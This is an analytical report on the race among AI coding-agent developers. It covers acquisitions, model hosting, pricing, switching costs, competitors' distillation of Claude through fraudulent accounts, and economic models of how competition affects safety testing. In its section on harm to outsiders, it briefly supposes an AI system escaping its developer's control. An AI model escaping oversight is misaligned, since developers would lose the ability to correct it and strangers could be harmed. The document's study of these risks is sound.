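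OpenAI gave its reasons in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. It wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms of service, because after Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms by training on the outputs of its models (distillation). OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, so it could not wait to see how SpaceX behaved.

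OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since Codex competes with Cursor. Anthropic had set a precedent in June 2025, when it cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude after news that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. But OpenAI could have done more if it had mainly wanted to hurt Cursor. It gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed, about eleven weeks, and developers would still have been able to use OpenAI's models in the editor through their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices.

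OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended the deadline when it arrived, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The agreement adds protections on how SpaceX and its users may use the models and their outputs, which suggests that distillation was a real concern and not just a pretext. The editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had said in August that it would withhold. More developers and businesses will also get access to Astra under the deal (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models*).

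On November 30, SpaceX renamed the Cursor editor "Grok Build", which had been the name of its own terminal coding tool. The editor kept the harness that had made Cursor popular, as Bonifacic notes in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), and the terminal tool now runs on that harness too. The terminal tool supports models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

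SpaceX has also made it easier for users to switch from competitors' coding tools. They can import their Claude Code settings into its terminal tool and continue sessions they began in Claude Code or Codex. SpaceX also rewrote the window in which users manage their agents, so that one person can run dozens or hundreds at once. SpaceX says a small team using Grok Build finished the rewrite in weeks, when it had expected to need months.

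Anthropic has kept supplying Claude to Cursor, even though SpaceX bought the editor partly to compete with Anthropic. Anthropic has a reason to avoid a dispute because it depends on SpaceX for computing power, and it earns money whenever a Grok Build user picks Claude. SpaceX needs Claude just as much for now, because customers who chose Cursor for its range of models could leave if it offered fewer.

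### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

Microsoft opened GitHub Copilot to other developers' models much earlier. Copilot ran only on OpenAI's models until October 2024, when GitHub announced that users could also choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In February 2026, GitHub began offering the Claude and Codex agents themselves, so customers could give a task to a competitor's agent without leaving Microsoft's product.

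Microsoft has relied less on its own models. It released a general language model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. Raptor mini, a small coding model that GitHub added to Copilot that autumn, was a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini with extra training. Relying on other developers is less risky for Microsoft because it has stakes in both leading suppliers. It is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

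This approach has kept Copilot in use at large companies, where it still led in a16z's survey, partly because many of them prefer established suppliers. But GitHub has to pay for the outside models it offers, and Copilot's popularity isn't evidence that Microsoft could build a competitive coding model itself.

Amazon built its own harness, Kiro, which ran on Anthropic's Claude at launch. Kiro is a code editor with an agent, and it came out as a preview in July 2025. It first turns a request into written requirements, a design and a list of tasks, which the programmer can correct before the agent writes any code. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud, so like Google it earns something when a programmer prefers Claude Code. In late 2025 Amazon reportedly told its engineers to use Kiro rather than outside tools, and a number of them pressed for permission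 to use Claude Code instead.

Meta started further behind. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI laboratory, and said the model still had gaps in coding and long agentic tasks. It has spent heavily on staff, and The Next Web reports offers of up to $300 million over four years to keep top AI researchers, though these were for AI work in general. By August Meta, like xAI, was ahead of Google on Artificial Analysis' general index, but that ranking doesn't show whether Meta had caught up in coding.

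### Cheap open-weight models from China

Chinese developers have competed mainly on price, often with open-weight models. They publish these models' parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run the models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, both released in July 2025, were early examples aimed at coding agents.

Publishing a model pushes its price down because any cloud company can offer it, and a host that charges much more than its computers cost will lose customers to a cheaper one. Buyers who would not send private code to a company in China can also run a published model on their own machines. Programmers can keep Claude Code and replace only the model behind it, because Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, accept requests in the format that Anthropic uses.

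In June 2026, MiniMax M3, from the Shanghai developer MiniMax, cost $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, according to Kilo's *Congratulations to the Cursor team!*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30. If an agent takes forty steps on a task, reading 1.64 million tokens and writing 20,000, the task costs about $0.52 with MiniMax M3 and $8.80 with GPT-5.5, before any discount for repeated text.

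Saving $8.28 per task adds up to a lot of money for a company that runs thousands of such tasks a day, but it pays for only about five minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. The cheaper model is therefore the worse choice if it causes more than five extra minutes of checking and repair per task. That may be why many companies still pay for the most expensive models.

Kilo, which sells a coding agent that works with many models, argues that models are converging in quality. It benefits if customers believe this, and the scores it lists don't settle the matter because they come from three different tests. It reports 82.7% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 59.0% for MiniMax M3 on SWE-bench Pro, and 62.0 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code on Moonshot's own benchmark.

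There is better evidence that companies use cheap models for part of their work. The Next Web reports that some have moved to open-source harnesses that send tasks to cheaper models, and that a few claim to have cut their costs by 97%. Even if the cheap model costs one-fortieth as much, a company would have to send it over 99% of the work to save that much, unless the new harness also uses fewer tokens. The heavy use of Xiaomi's cheap model on OpenRouter in April is also consistent with companies using cheap models for some work.

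The Chinese models have also helped American companies compete with one another. Because Moonshot had published its models, Cursor could use its limited computing power to make them better at programming instead of training a model from scratch.

### Buying, hosting, building and cutting prices

The companies that fell behind have used four main methods, and most have used more than one.

| Method | Main examples | Result by early December 2026 |
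| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying a company | SpaceX and Cursor | gained a product earning about $4.6 billion a year, roughly half the estimate for Codex |
| Hosting rivals' models | GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Grok Build | Copilot still widely used in large companies, but hosts pay their competitors and can lose access |
| Building better models | OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta | OpenAI gained millions of users and Google tied with Anthropic on a benchmark; xAI and Meta improved in general, with less known about coding |
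| Cutting prices | Chinese developers, Google | heavy use measured in tokens, much less revenue |

Building their own models has worked best so far, since only OpenAI and Google have come close to Anthropic and both did it that way. But it is slow, and few companies can do it. Buying Cursor gave SpaceX thousands of paying business customers at once, but many of them had come for Claude and GPT, and SpaceX still has to persuade them to use Grok. Hosting rivals' models gives a company with a weak model time to catch up, but it also sends money to those rivals. Low prices work best on tasks that a cheaper model can already do reliably, so their effect should grow as cheap models improve.

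## What does it take to catch up?

To catch up, a lagging firm needs to build an agent about as good as the leader's and then get the leader's customers to try it. Building the agent requires training tasks, computing power and experienced staff, and often takes most of a year. Winning customers can be much quicker, because a programmer can now switch agents in an afternoon.

### Training tasks with automatic checks

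Practice on realistic tasks improves the model itself, but these tasks take work to prepare. To turn an old bug into a task, someone has to restore the codebase to its state before the fix, install the library versions it used then, and confirm that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. John Yang, Kilian Lieret and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this work in *SWE-smith*. They took codebases that already ran, broke them in many small ways, and kept the changes that made a test fail. This gave them about 50,000 tasks from 128 public codebases.

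A task is useful only if its difficulty suits the model. In the training method with 16 attempts per task, the model learns nothing when all the attempts pass or all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that the task teaches the model something is

1 − *p*¹⁶ − (1 − *p*)¹⁶

At *p* = 50% this is almost 100%, but at 1% or 99% it is only about 15%. Tasks therefore eventually become less useful for training as a model improves. A firm that is far behind can still train its model on thousands of public tasks that the leader's model always solves. As it nears the frontier, it needs new tasks that only the best models can sometimes solve, and those are expensive. That may be why Google was in talks to buy the startup Mechanize.

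### The harness

A better harness can help even if the model stays the same. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SWE-agent* by giving GPT-4 Turbo 300 tasks from SWE-bench. It solved 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with commands designed for a language model. These included a file viewer that showed at most 100 lines at a time and an editor that rejected changes containing syntax errors.

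A weaker harness is probably the easiest gap to close, because rivals can see how a good one behaves and the code of several, including Codex, is public. But a copied harness may not work as well with another firm's model, because developers also train their models to use their own tools.

The harness and model together determine how many tokens a task needs. Huxiu's *Codex500万用户福利被怼“作秀* (2026) describes a developer who had Codex and Claude Code each connect a program to the design tool Figma. Codex used about 72,000 tokens and Claude Code about 235,000. One task can't show which agent is cheaper in general, but a gap that large would matter to a customer who pays by the token.

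### Records of which edits users accept

Every time a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion, the company behind the tool learns something about what programmers want. Cursor explained in September 2025 how it trained its completion model on these records. In its simplified example, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

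0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Cursor's new model learns to make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Cursor reported that the model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

A firm with more users collects more of these records, which helps a leader stay ahead. SpaceX gained a large supply when it bought Cursor. But the advantage is smaller for agents than for completion tools, because a programmer might judge hundreds of completions a day and only a few long agent tasks. Business contracts also often forbid training on customers' code. When Anthropic began training on its users' coding sessions in 2025, it included only personal accounts whose owners had not opted out. Acceptance is also an imperfect signal, since a programmer in a hurry may accept code with a bug.

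### Computing power and staff

Reinforcement learning on long tasks uses a lot of computing power. If a developer trains on 10,000 tasks with 16 attempts each, and each attempt reads 1.64 million tokens, as in the forty-step example, one pass through the tasks involves reading about 260 billion tokens, though reusing stored text reduces the computation needed for most of that. Once the agent is popular, the firm needs more computing power to serve customers. Both Cursor and Google's own researchers have run short of computing power.

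Experienced staff save a firm from repeating other people's mistakes. Developers seldom publish their failed training runs, but the people who ran them remember what went wrong. Rivals can hire these people quickly in California, where the law voids almost all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. But Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made some of its staff in Britain wait up to a year before joining a competitor.

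A lagging firm doesn't always need to hire famous researchers to catch up. Google lost several of Gemini's leaders in the summer of 2026 and still matched Anthropic on the Coding Agent Index in November. Some of their work may have gone into Gemini 4 before they left, so the result doesn't show they were easy to replace.

### Distribution through existing products

A company with a popular product can offer its coding agent to that product's paying customers. In the spring of 2026, more than 9 million paying business users relied on ChatGPT for work, according to OpenAI's *Codex flexible pricing for teams*. OpenAI gave eligible businesses $100 in credits for each new team member who started using Codex on its own, up to $500 per team. The number of Codex users on its business plans had already grown sixfold since January.

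OpenAI also enlisted large consulting and IT firms to bring Codex to their clients. OpenAI's *Scaling Codex to enterprises worldwide* (2026), which announced the partnerships, reported that the number of developers using Codex each week had risen from 3 million to 4 million in two weeks. The partnerships were too new to explain that rise.

Access to many customers doesn't make up for a weak coding agent. Google has billions of users and a large cloud business, but it still trailed in coding until its models improved. OpenAI's existing customers made a real difference only once Codex was good enough to keep them.

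### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can give a lagging firm some of the leader's skill without the cost of developing it. To distill a coding agent, the firm gives the stronger model many tasks and records each step, including the files it opens, the commands it runs and the changes it makes. The firm then trains its own model to imitate the attempts that pass each task's tests.

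SWE-smith tried this openly, training a fairly small open model on about 5,000 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model solved 40.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with a little over 60% for Claude itself. Training on a small number of Claude's solutions therefore closed much of the gap.

Most large developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and said they targeted agentic coding and tool use. It attributed over 3.4 million to Moonshot, covering coding, data analysis and agents that operate a computer, and about 150,000 to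 DeepSeek, including some in which Claude graded answers for reinforcement learning.

The volume matters more for some of these firms than for others. If a coding task takes forty exchanges, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cover about 325,000 tasks, or 65 times as many as the SWE-smith team used. DeepSeek's exchanges would cover fewer than 4,000. The value also depends on what a firm asks for. Anthropic says the firms sometimes aimed to generate new tasks for reinforcement learning. A model trained on such tasks could in principle become better than Claude at them, because it learns from its own attempts as well as from Claude's.

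In June Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that operators linked to Alibaba allegedly had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, through almost 25,000 accounts. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, fewer than a single forty-step coding task needs. Each account therefore looks like it belongs to a light user, so Anthropic has to look for patterns across many accounts. It says it found identical payment methods, coordinated timing and prompts that repeated with small variations. One reseller of access managed more than 20,000 accounts and mixed these requests with those of ordinary customers.

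The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters. The most direct reply came from Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Tian called the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic and argued that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is common, so this argument doesn't answer the charge about fake accounts.

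Anthropic says it traced accounts through internet addresses and other records, sometimes to specific researchers, and that industry partners saw the same activity. These details make the charges plausible, but Anthropic has not published the records that would let outsiders check them. It also competes with these companies and uses the accusations to argue for stricter US controls on chip exports. Musk's admission about xAI and OpenAI's models shows that Chinese firms aren't the only ones involved.

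Distillation is less useful to a firm that wants to overtake the leader, because the best model it can learn from is one the leader has already released. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This warning is reasonable for coding, because examples of repaired bugs don't teach a model which requests to refuse. The firm could still add its own safeguards.

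### Why customers can leave quickly

Many heavy users work with more than one coding agent. Huxiu cites a ranking by the tracking service CostHawk of 100 people who use coding agents intensively, of whom 96 used Claude Code, 43 used Codex, and 40 used more than one tool. Claude Code produced 88.9% of their tokens, partly because it seems to use more tokens per task. Huxiu also describes programmers who plan with Claude and let Codex write the code, and one who used Claude before Americans woke up and Codex once Claude became slow. People who enter such rankings are unusual, but these habits make sense for anyone who runs into usage limits.

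A model router makes switching automatic by choosing a model for each task based on quality, speed and cost. Replit, a service on which people create apps by describing them, introduced one in August 2026. Replit's *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, the router matched the quality of an earlier mode at 65% lower cost. Business customers can restrict the router to approved models, and users on the Core and Pro plans can still choose a model themselves.

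When a customer uses a router, a developer like Anthropic has to compete for each task and can lose a large share of the customer's work while keeping the customer. A week before Replit released its router, it chose OpenAI's cheap Luna model for a new free mode. An 80% cut in Luna's token price helped persuade it, according to *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* (Forlini, 2026). Replit still offered Anthropic's models on December 2, when outages.live's *Replit* (2026) recorded a fault with them.

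Replit's users don't have to set anything up when the model changes, but a programmer who moves from Claude Code to Codex does. They may have written instructions for the agent, saved common commands, and added hooks, which are scripts that run at set moments, such as before the agent edits a file. They may also have connected the agent to databases and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such links. Rebuilding this setup is the main switching cost, meaning the time, money and risk of moving to another product.

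OpenAI released an import tool to make switching to Codex easier. According to OpenAI's *Migrate to Codex*, the tool finds an existing agent's instructions, settings, MCP connections and hooks, along with sessions from the last 30 days, and converts what it can. Codex then offers to help with the rest. In July, OpenAI extended its command-line import to cover Cursor, according to Vaughan's *The /import Expansion in v0.145* (2026).

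OpenAI advises users to check imported permissions, logins and hooks, because they may behave differently in Codex. A missed difference could lead to lost files, for instance if a hook that used to block deletion no longer ran. OpenAI also tells companies that sell plugins to submit them again, because approval from Anthropic doesn't carry over.

### A switching decision in numbers

On May 13, 2026, OpenAI offered businesses two free months of Codex if they applied within 30 days. Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026) reports that the offer covered only people who were not already on an OpenAI business plan. OpenAI ended the offer on schedule, citing "a month of strong demand" in *The Codex enterprise promotion is now closed*, but did not publish how many companies had switched.

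OpenAI paired the offer with the import tool because a lower price alone may not cover the cost of switching. Suppose a developer pays $2,400 a year for a coding agent and a rival of equal quality costs a third less. Switching saves $800 in the first year. If switching takes ten hours and the developer's time is worth $100 an hour, it costs $1,000, so staying is cheaper that year. An import tool that cuts the work to two hours lowers that cost to $200, and the developer comes out $600 ahead by switching.

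| Case | Saving in the first year | Cost of switching | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | $800 | $1,000 | −$200 |
| Two free months | $1,067 | $1,000 | $67 |
| Migration tool | $800 | $200 | $600 |
| Both | $1,067 | $200 | $867 |

The tool is worth three times as much to this developer as the free months. Each extra user of the tool costs OpenAI little, while every free month uses computing power. Without the free months, the break-even point is eight hours, so the outcome depends on how much the developer has built around the old agent.

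Switching is more attractive to a programmer who looks further ahead, since two years of savings would cover the $1,000 even without help. But a programmer who expects the best agent to change again within months can't count on two years of savings. Quality can also matter more than price. If the cheaper agent causes one extra hour of corrections a month, that costs $1,200 a year and cancels the saving.

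### How leaders keep their customers

Anthropic answered OpenAI's offer in less than an hour. It raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% until July 13, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Locked in a Freebie War* (2026). For the developer in the example, who pays $200 a month, the extra usage over two months is worth at most $200, which would not have outweighed the migration tool.

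Higher limits are nevertheless a well-targeted way to keep subscribers. Huxiu reports that limits were a main reason for switching to Codex and that 80% to 90% of subscribers use far less than even the cheapest plan allows. A price cut would benefit every subscriber, while higher limits help only the heavy users who might leave. Suppose 100 subscribers each pay $200 a month, and ten of them reach their limits by using tokens worth $1,000 each at list prices. Cutting the price by a third would lose about $6,700 a month. Giving the ten heavy users 50% more tokens would cost $5,000 at list prices, and less in actual computing costs.

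Companies set these limits in a market where flat subscriptions already sell tokens cheaply. According to an analysis that Huxiu cites, Claude's $200 plan included usage that would cost over $1,000 at the prices businesses pay per token. Light users offset some of this, so the company doesn't necessarily lose money on the plan as a whole. OpenAI did the same in the spring by temporarily doubling the Codex allowance on its $100 plan. *Codex for Open Source* (Willison, 2026) reports that both companies also gave maintainers of popular open-source projects six free months of their $200 plans, worth $1,200. Those maintainers influence which tools other programmers try.

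A leader can raise usage limits only if it has the computing power to serve the extra use. Anthropic announced higher limits for Claude together with its deal to rent computers from SpaceX, a competitor whose chips helped Anthropic keep customers from switching to another rival.

Bundling also makes leaving harder. Anthropic includes Claude Code in the same subscription as its chat product, so a customer who cancels loses both. OpenAI can do the same with ChatGPT and Codex, and its bundle is more powerful because it has more subscribers. Bundling therefore helps Anthropic keep its existing customers but also helps OpenAI win new ones.

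Leaders can also refuse to supply a rival, as Anthropic did with Windsurf and OpenAI planned to do with Cursor. When OpenAI seemed about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and mentioned scarce computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

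In January 2026 Anthropic also stopped outside harnesses such as OpenCode from using Claude through its flat-rate subscriptions, though their users could still pay by the token. These harnesses had given subscribers discounted tokens without tying them to Claude Code, so subscribers could have switched models by changing one setting. Tech Times reports that by June Anthropic was replacing flat-rate access for some agent use with a pool of credits.

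Cutoffs hurt the leader too, because every customer can see that it could be next. By June 2026, some of Anthropic's partners already feared its launches of competing apps, according to The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*. Access can also end for reasons outside a supplier's control. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic disabled its Mythos and Fable models worldwide that month after the US Commerce Department restricted them. A company that depends on coding agents therefore has good reason to keep a second supplier ready, which also makes it easier to leave the first.

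### Does a leader have less reason to innovate?

Economists have long argued about whether leaders or challengers try harder to innovate. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from inventing something better than a newcomer would, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Later economists named this the replacement effect. Suppose a leader makes $10 billion a year from its agent and a better agent would make $12 billion. The leader would gain $2 billion a year from inventing it, while a newcomer that took over the whole market would gain $12 billion.

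Arrow assumed that nobody could enter the monopolist's market. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). If a rival invents the better agent first and the two companies then share the market, the leader might earn $3 billion and the rival $5 billion. Inventing the agent first is therefore worth $9 billion to the leader (the $12 billion it would earn by doing so, minus $3 billion) but only $5 billion to the rival, so the leader has more reason to innovate.

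Anthropic's behaviour fits the second argument better. The company bills mostly by use, so a model that does a task for less replaces some of its own revenue. Arrow's effect would make it reluctant to release such a model. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by 40%, according to the company's share filing. With OpenAI and Google so close, customers who wanted cheaper work could have bought it elsewhere.

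Google neglected coding in 2025 while it was busy defending search. This is better evidence that a large company can run short of attention and computing power than it is of the replacement effect, because coding agents take little business from Google search.

### Who can learn from a rival?

In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm needs related knowledge of its own to recognise the value of an outside idea, understand it and use it. A firm's own research therefore produces inventions and makes the firm better at learning from other people's. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to understand what it has missed. Cohen and Levinthal supported the argument with data on research spending in American manufacturing.

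The theory predicts that firms with strong AI research will catch up faster once someone else has shown what works. OpenAI and Google did, and both had years of experience training models, so they could turn to coding agents without starting from scratch. xAI had some of that experience and plenty of chips, but it seems to have lacked knowledge of how programmers work, which it gained by buying Cursor.

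Distillation also supports the theory, though it looks like an exception. If Anthropic's account is right, MiniMax could redirect its requests to a new Claude model within a day only because it already had a system for collecting the outputs and training on them. Open-weight models reduce how much a firm needs to know, as Cursor showed when it built on a Moonshot model, but Cursor knew a lot about programming and had its own data.

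Microsoft and Amazon are harder to explain by absorptive capacity. Both have large research teams and have sold Claude to programmers, but their coding products still rely heavily on other developers' models. Their contracts with those developers and their stakes in them may explain this better than a lack of knowledge. It is also easy to credit any firm with enough absorptive capacity after it has caught up, so these few cases only weakly support the theory.

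### Close rivals and firms far behind

Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues studied what stronger competition does to innovation in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). In their model two firms compete, and a firm that is behind must catch up before it can take the lead. Let a leader's profit be *π* and the laggard's zero. If the firms are level, each earns (1 − Δ)*π*, where Δ measures how hard they compete and lies between one half and one. The immediate gains from one successful innovation are

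gain from pulling ahead of an equal rival = *π* − (1 − Δ)*π* = Δ*π*

gain from catching up with a leader = (1 − Δ)*π*

If *π* is $10 billion and Δ = 0.5, pulling ahead and catching up are each worth $5 billion. If competition is fiercer, with Δ = 0.9, pulling ahead is worth $9 billion and catching up only $1 billion. Competition therefore encourages close rivals to innovate and discourages firms that are behind. Aghion and colleagues compared patents and profit margins in 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, as their model predicts.

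Close rivals in coding have behaved roughly as predicted. Anthropic and OpenAI have released better models in quick succession, and so did Google while it was catching up. But AI developers were already improving their models quickly before the gap narrowed, so it is hard to say how much of this pace comes from competition.

The prediction for firms far behind has been less accurate. SpaceX paid heavily for Cursor when xAI was well behind, and Google increased its effort in coding after falling behind, even though prices were falling. Microsoft and Amazon fit the model better because they relied on rivals' AI in their coding products. But they also earn money when Claude succeeds, which is a reason to hold back that the model leaves out.

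The model may fail for SpaceX and Google because it counts only profits from the market itself. Both companies can pay to catch up with money from their other businesses or, in SpaceX's case, with highly valued shares. They may also expect gains beyond coding revenue, such as from selling agents to every office or using them to speed up their own AI research. If so, low profits from catching up would not discourage them much.

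## What does theory say a race does to safety effort?

Most formal models predict that close competition reduces safety effort, meaning the time, staff and computing power a developer puts into testing and safeguards, and the delay it accepts for them. The prediction is strongest when the first to finish gets nearly all the reward and a mistake harms everyone. Coding agents fit these conditions only partly, because several firms earn money from them at once, each firm releases new models every few months, and customers leave a product that keeps failing them. Competition is therefore more likely to weaken safeguards that protect outsiders than those that protect customers.

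### A race with one winner

Many later papers cite a short model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) published in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never finish.

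Suppose one team has a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.5, for a score of 0.1. A rival with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.3 scores 0.2 and wins, although it is less capable. The chance of disaster is then 0.7, compared with 0.5 if the more capable team had won.

The more capable team could win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.4, but its rival could then cut further. How far the cutting goes depends on how much each team minds losing. In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

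If the teams know one another's capabilities, the cutting stops when the second-best team no longer gains from it. Let the leader be ahead by Δ. The second team can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, or cut its own safety level to just below *s* − Δ and win, which is worth almost *s* − Δ. The two are equal when the leader's safety level is

*s* = Δ / *e*

In the example, the lead is 0.1. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. At an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the lead were 0.5 and enmity stayed at 0.5, the leader could maintain complete safety.

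Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know no one's capability, not even their own. The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
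| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity and more information generally make a disaster more likely. Information adds risk because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. But adding teams can also lower the risk. If capabilities range up to 10, enmity is 1 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

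### How a product market differs

Developers of coding agents know roughly how their agents compare, because benchmarks cover every released model. The version of the race model in which capabilities are known therefore fits them best, though it doesn't account for unreleased models. It must also leave out something important, because it predicts that two tied leaders take no precautions, yet Anthropic and Google both kept testing their models after their agents tied on the Coding Agent Index in November.

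The original race model leaves out the fact that the race continues after each release. A developer that releases a model a month late loses some sales but can win customers back later, as OpenAI did with Codex. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that AI firms may be in such a perpetual race, and that speed matters less if being first brings little advantage. Low switching costs make a lead less valuable because it won't last, but they also mean that a late firm loses more customers in the meantime. If better agents speed up a developer's own research, a small lead could grow into a lasting one, and the market would look more like the original race model.

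Second place is also worth a lot in this market. Google owns part of Anthropic and earns money when customers use Claude, so its enmity towards Anthropic should be lower than OpenAI's. If the formula applies here, Google has less reason than OpenAI to cut precautions in order to beat Anthropic.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it privately and decide later. Either product may be unsafe, and a firm that releases before its rival gets a larger share of the market. But an early release also shows whether the product is safe, and the rival learns something about its own product because the two firms use similar technology.

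A firm may release its product too early to win market share, or wait for its rival to discover the problems. Rushing is more likely when being first brings a large advantage and the two firms' products are similar. As the products become more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from rushing to waiting for each other. At very high risk, neither releases early, which is also what they would choose if they cooperated. In some cases, it is stable for both firms to rush and also stable for both to wait. If they rush in such a case, each does so only because it expects the other to.

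In the model, a firm can end the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that runs on the developer's computers, but a developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Harm to buyers and harm to others

If a coding agent deletes a customer's database or leaks the customer's passwords, the customer can complain, sue or switch to another agent, so the developer has a commercial reason to prevent such failures. But a criminal who uses the same agent to break into a hospital's computers harms people who never bought it, as would an AI system that escaped its developer's control. Customers have little reason to pay extra to prevent harm to strangers, and many would not notice if a developer did less testing for these risks.

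Suppose one more month of testing would remove a 2% chance of a serious failure. The failure would cost the developer $3 billion in lost customers and legal claims, and would cost outsiders another $7 billion. The extra month is worth $60 million to the developer and $200 million to society, including the developer. If waiting costs the developer $40 million in sales, it runs the tests. If a close rival raises the cost of waiting to $100 million, the developer skips them, even though their value to society is twice that cost. If the developer had to pay the whole $10 billion, it would run the tests even with the rival close behind.

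Askell and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why drug companies, which also gain from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the consequences of their failures. These pressures are weaker for AI developers, because the harm can be spread across many people or be too large for a company to pay for, and customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that there is no established way to check, before a release, whether a developer has accepted too much risk.

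Competition can increase effort on the failures that buyers notice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells access to several competing firms, as Anthropic sells Claude to makers of coding tools. The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, since a safer product takes customers from rivals. The developer may invest too little because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. If its safety work would save the firms $10 million but let it raise its fees by only $5 million, it won't spend more than $5 million on that work. The model covers everyday errors, such as bad advice, but explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

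### When rivals can cooperate

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, argue that developers can avoid a race to the bottom and still compete on everything else. Suppose a developer thinks its rival will keep up its safety effort with probability *p*. Keeping up its own effort pays if

*p a* + (1 − *p*) *b* > *p c* + (1 − *p*) *d*

Here a developer's payoff is *a* if it and its rival both keep up their safety effort, *b* if only the rival cuts, *c* if only the developer cuts, and *d* if both cut.

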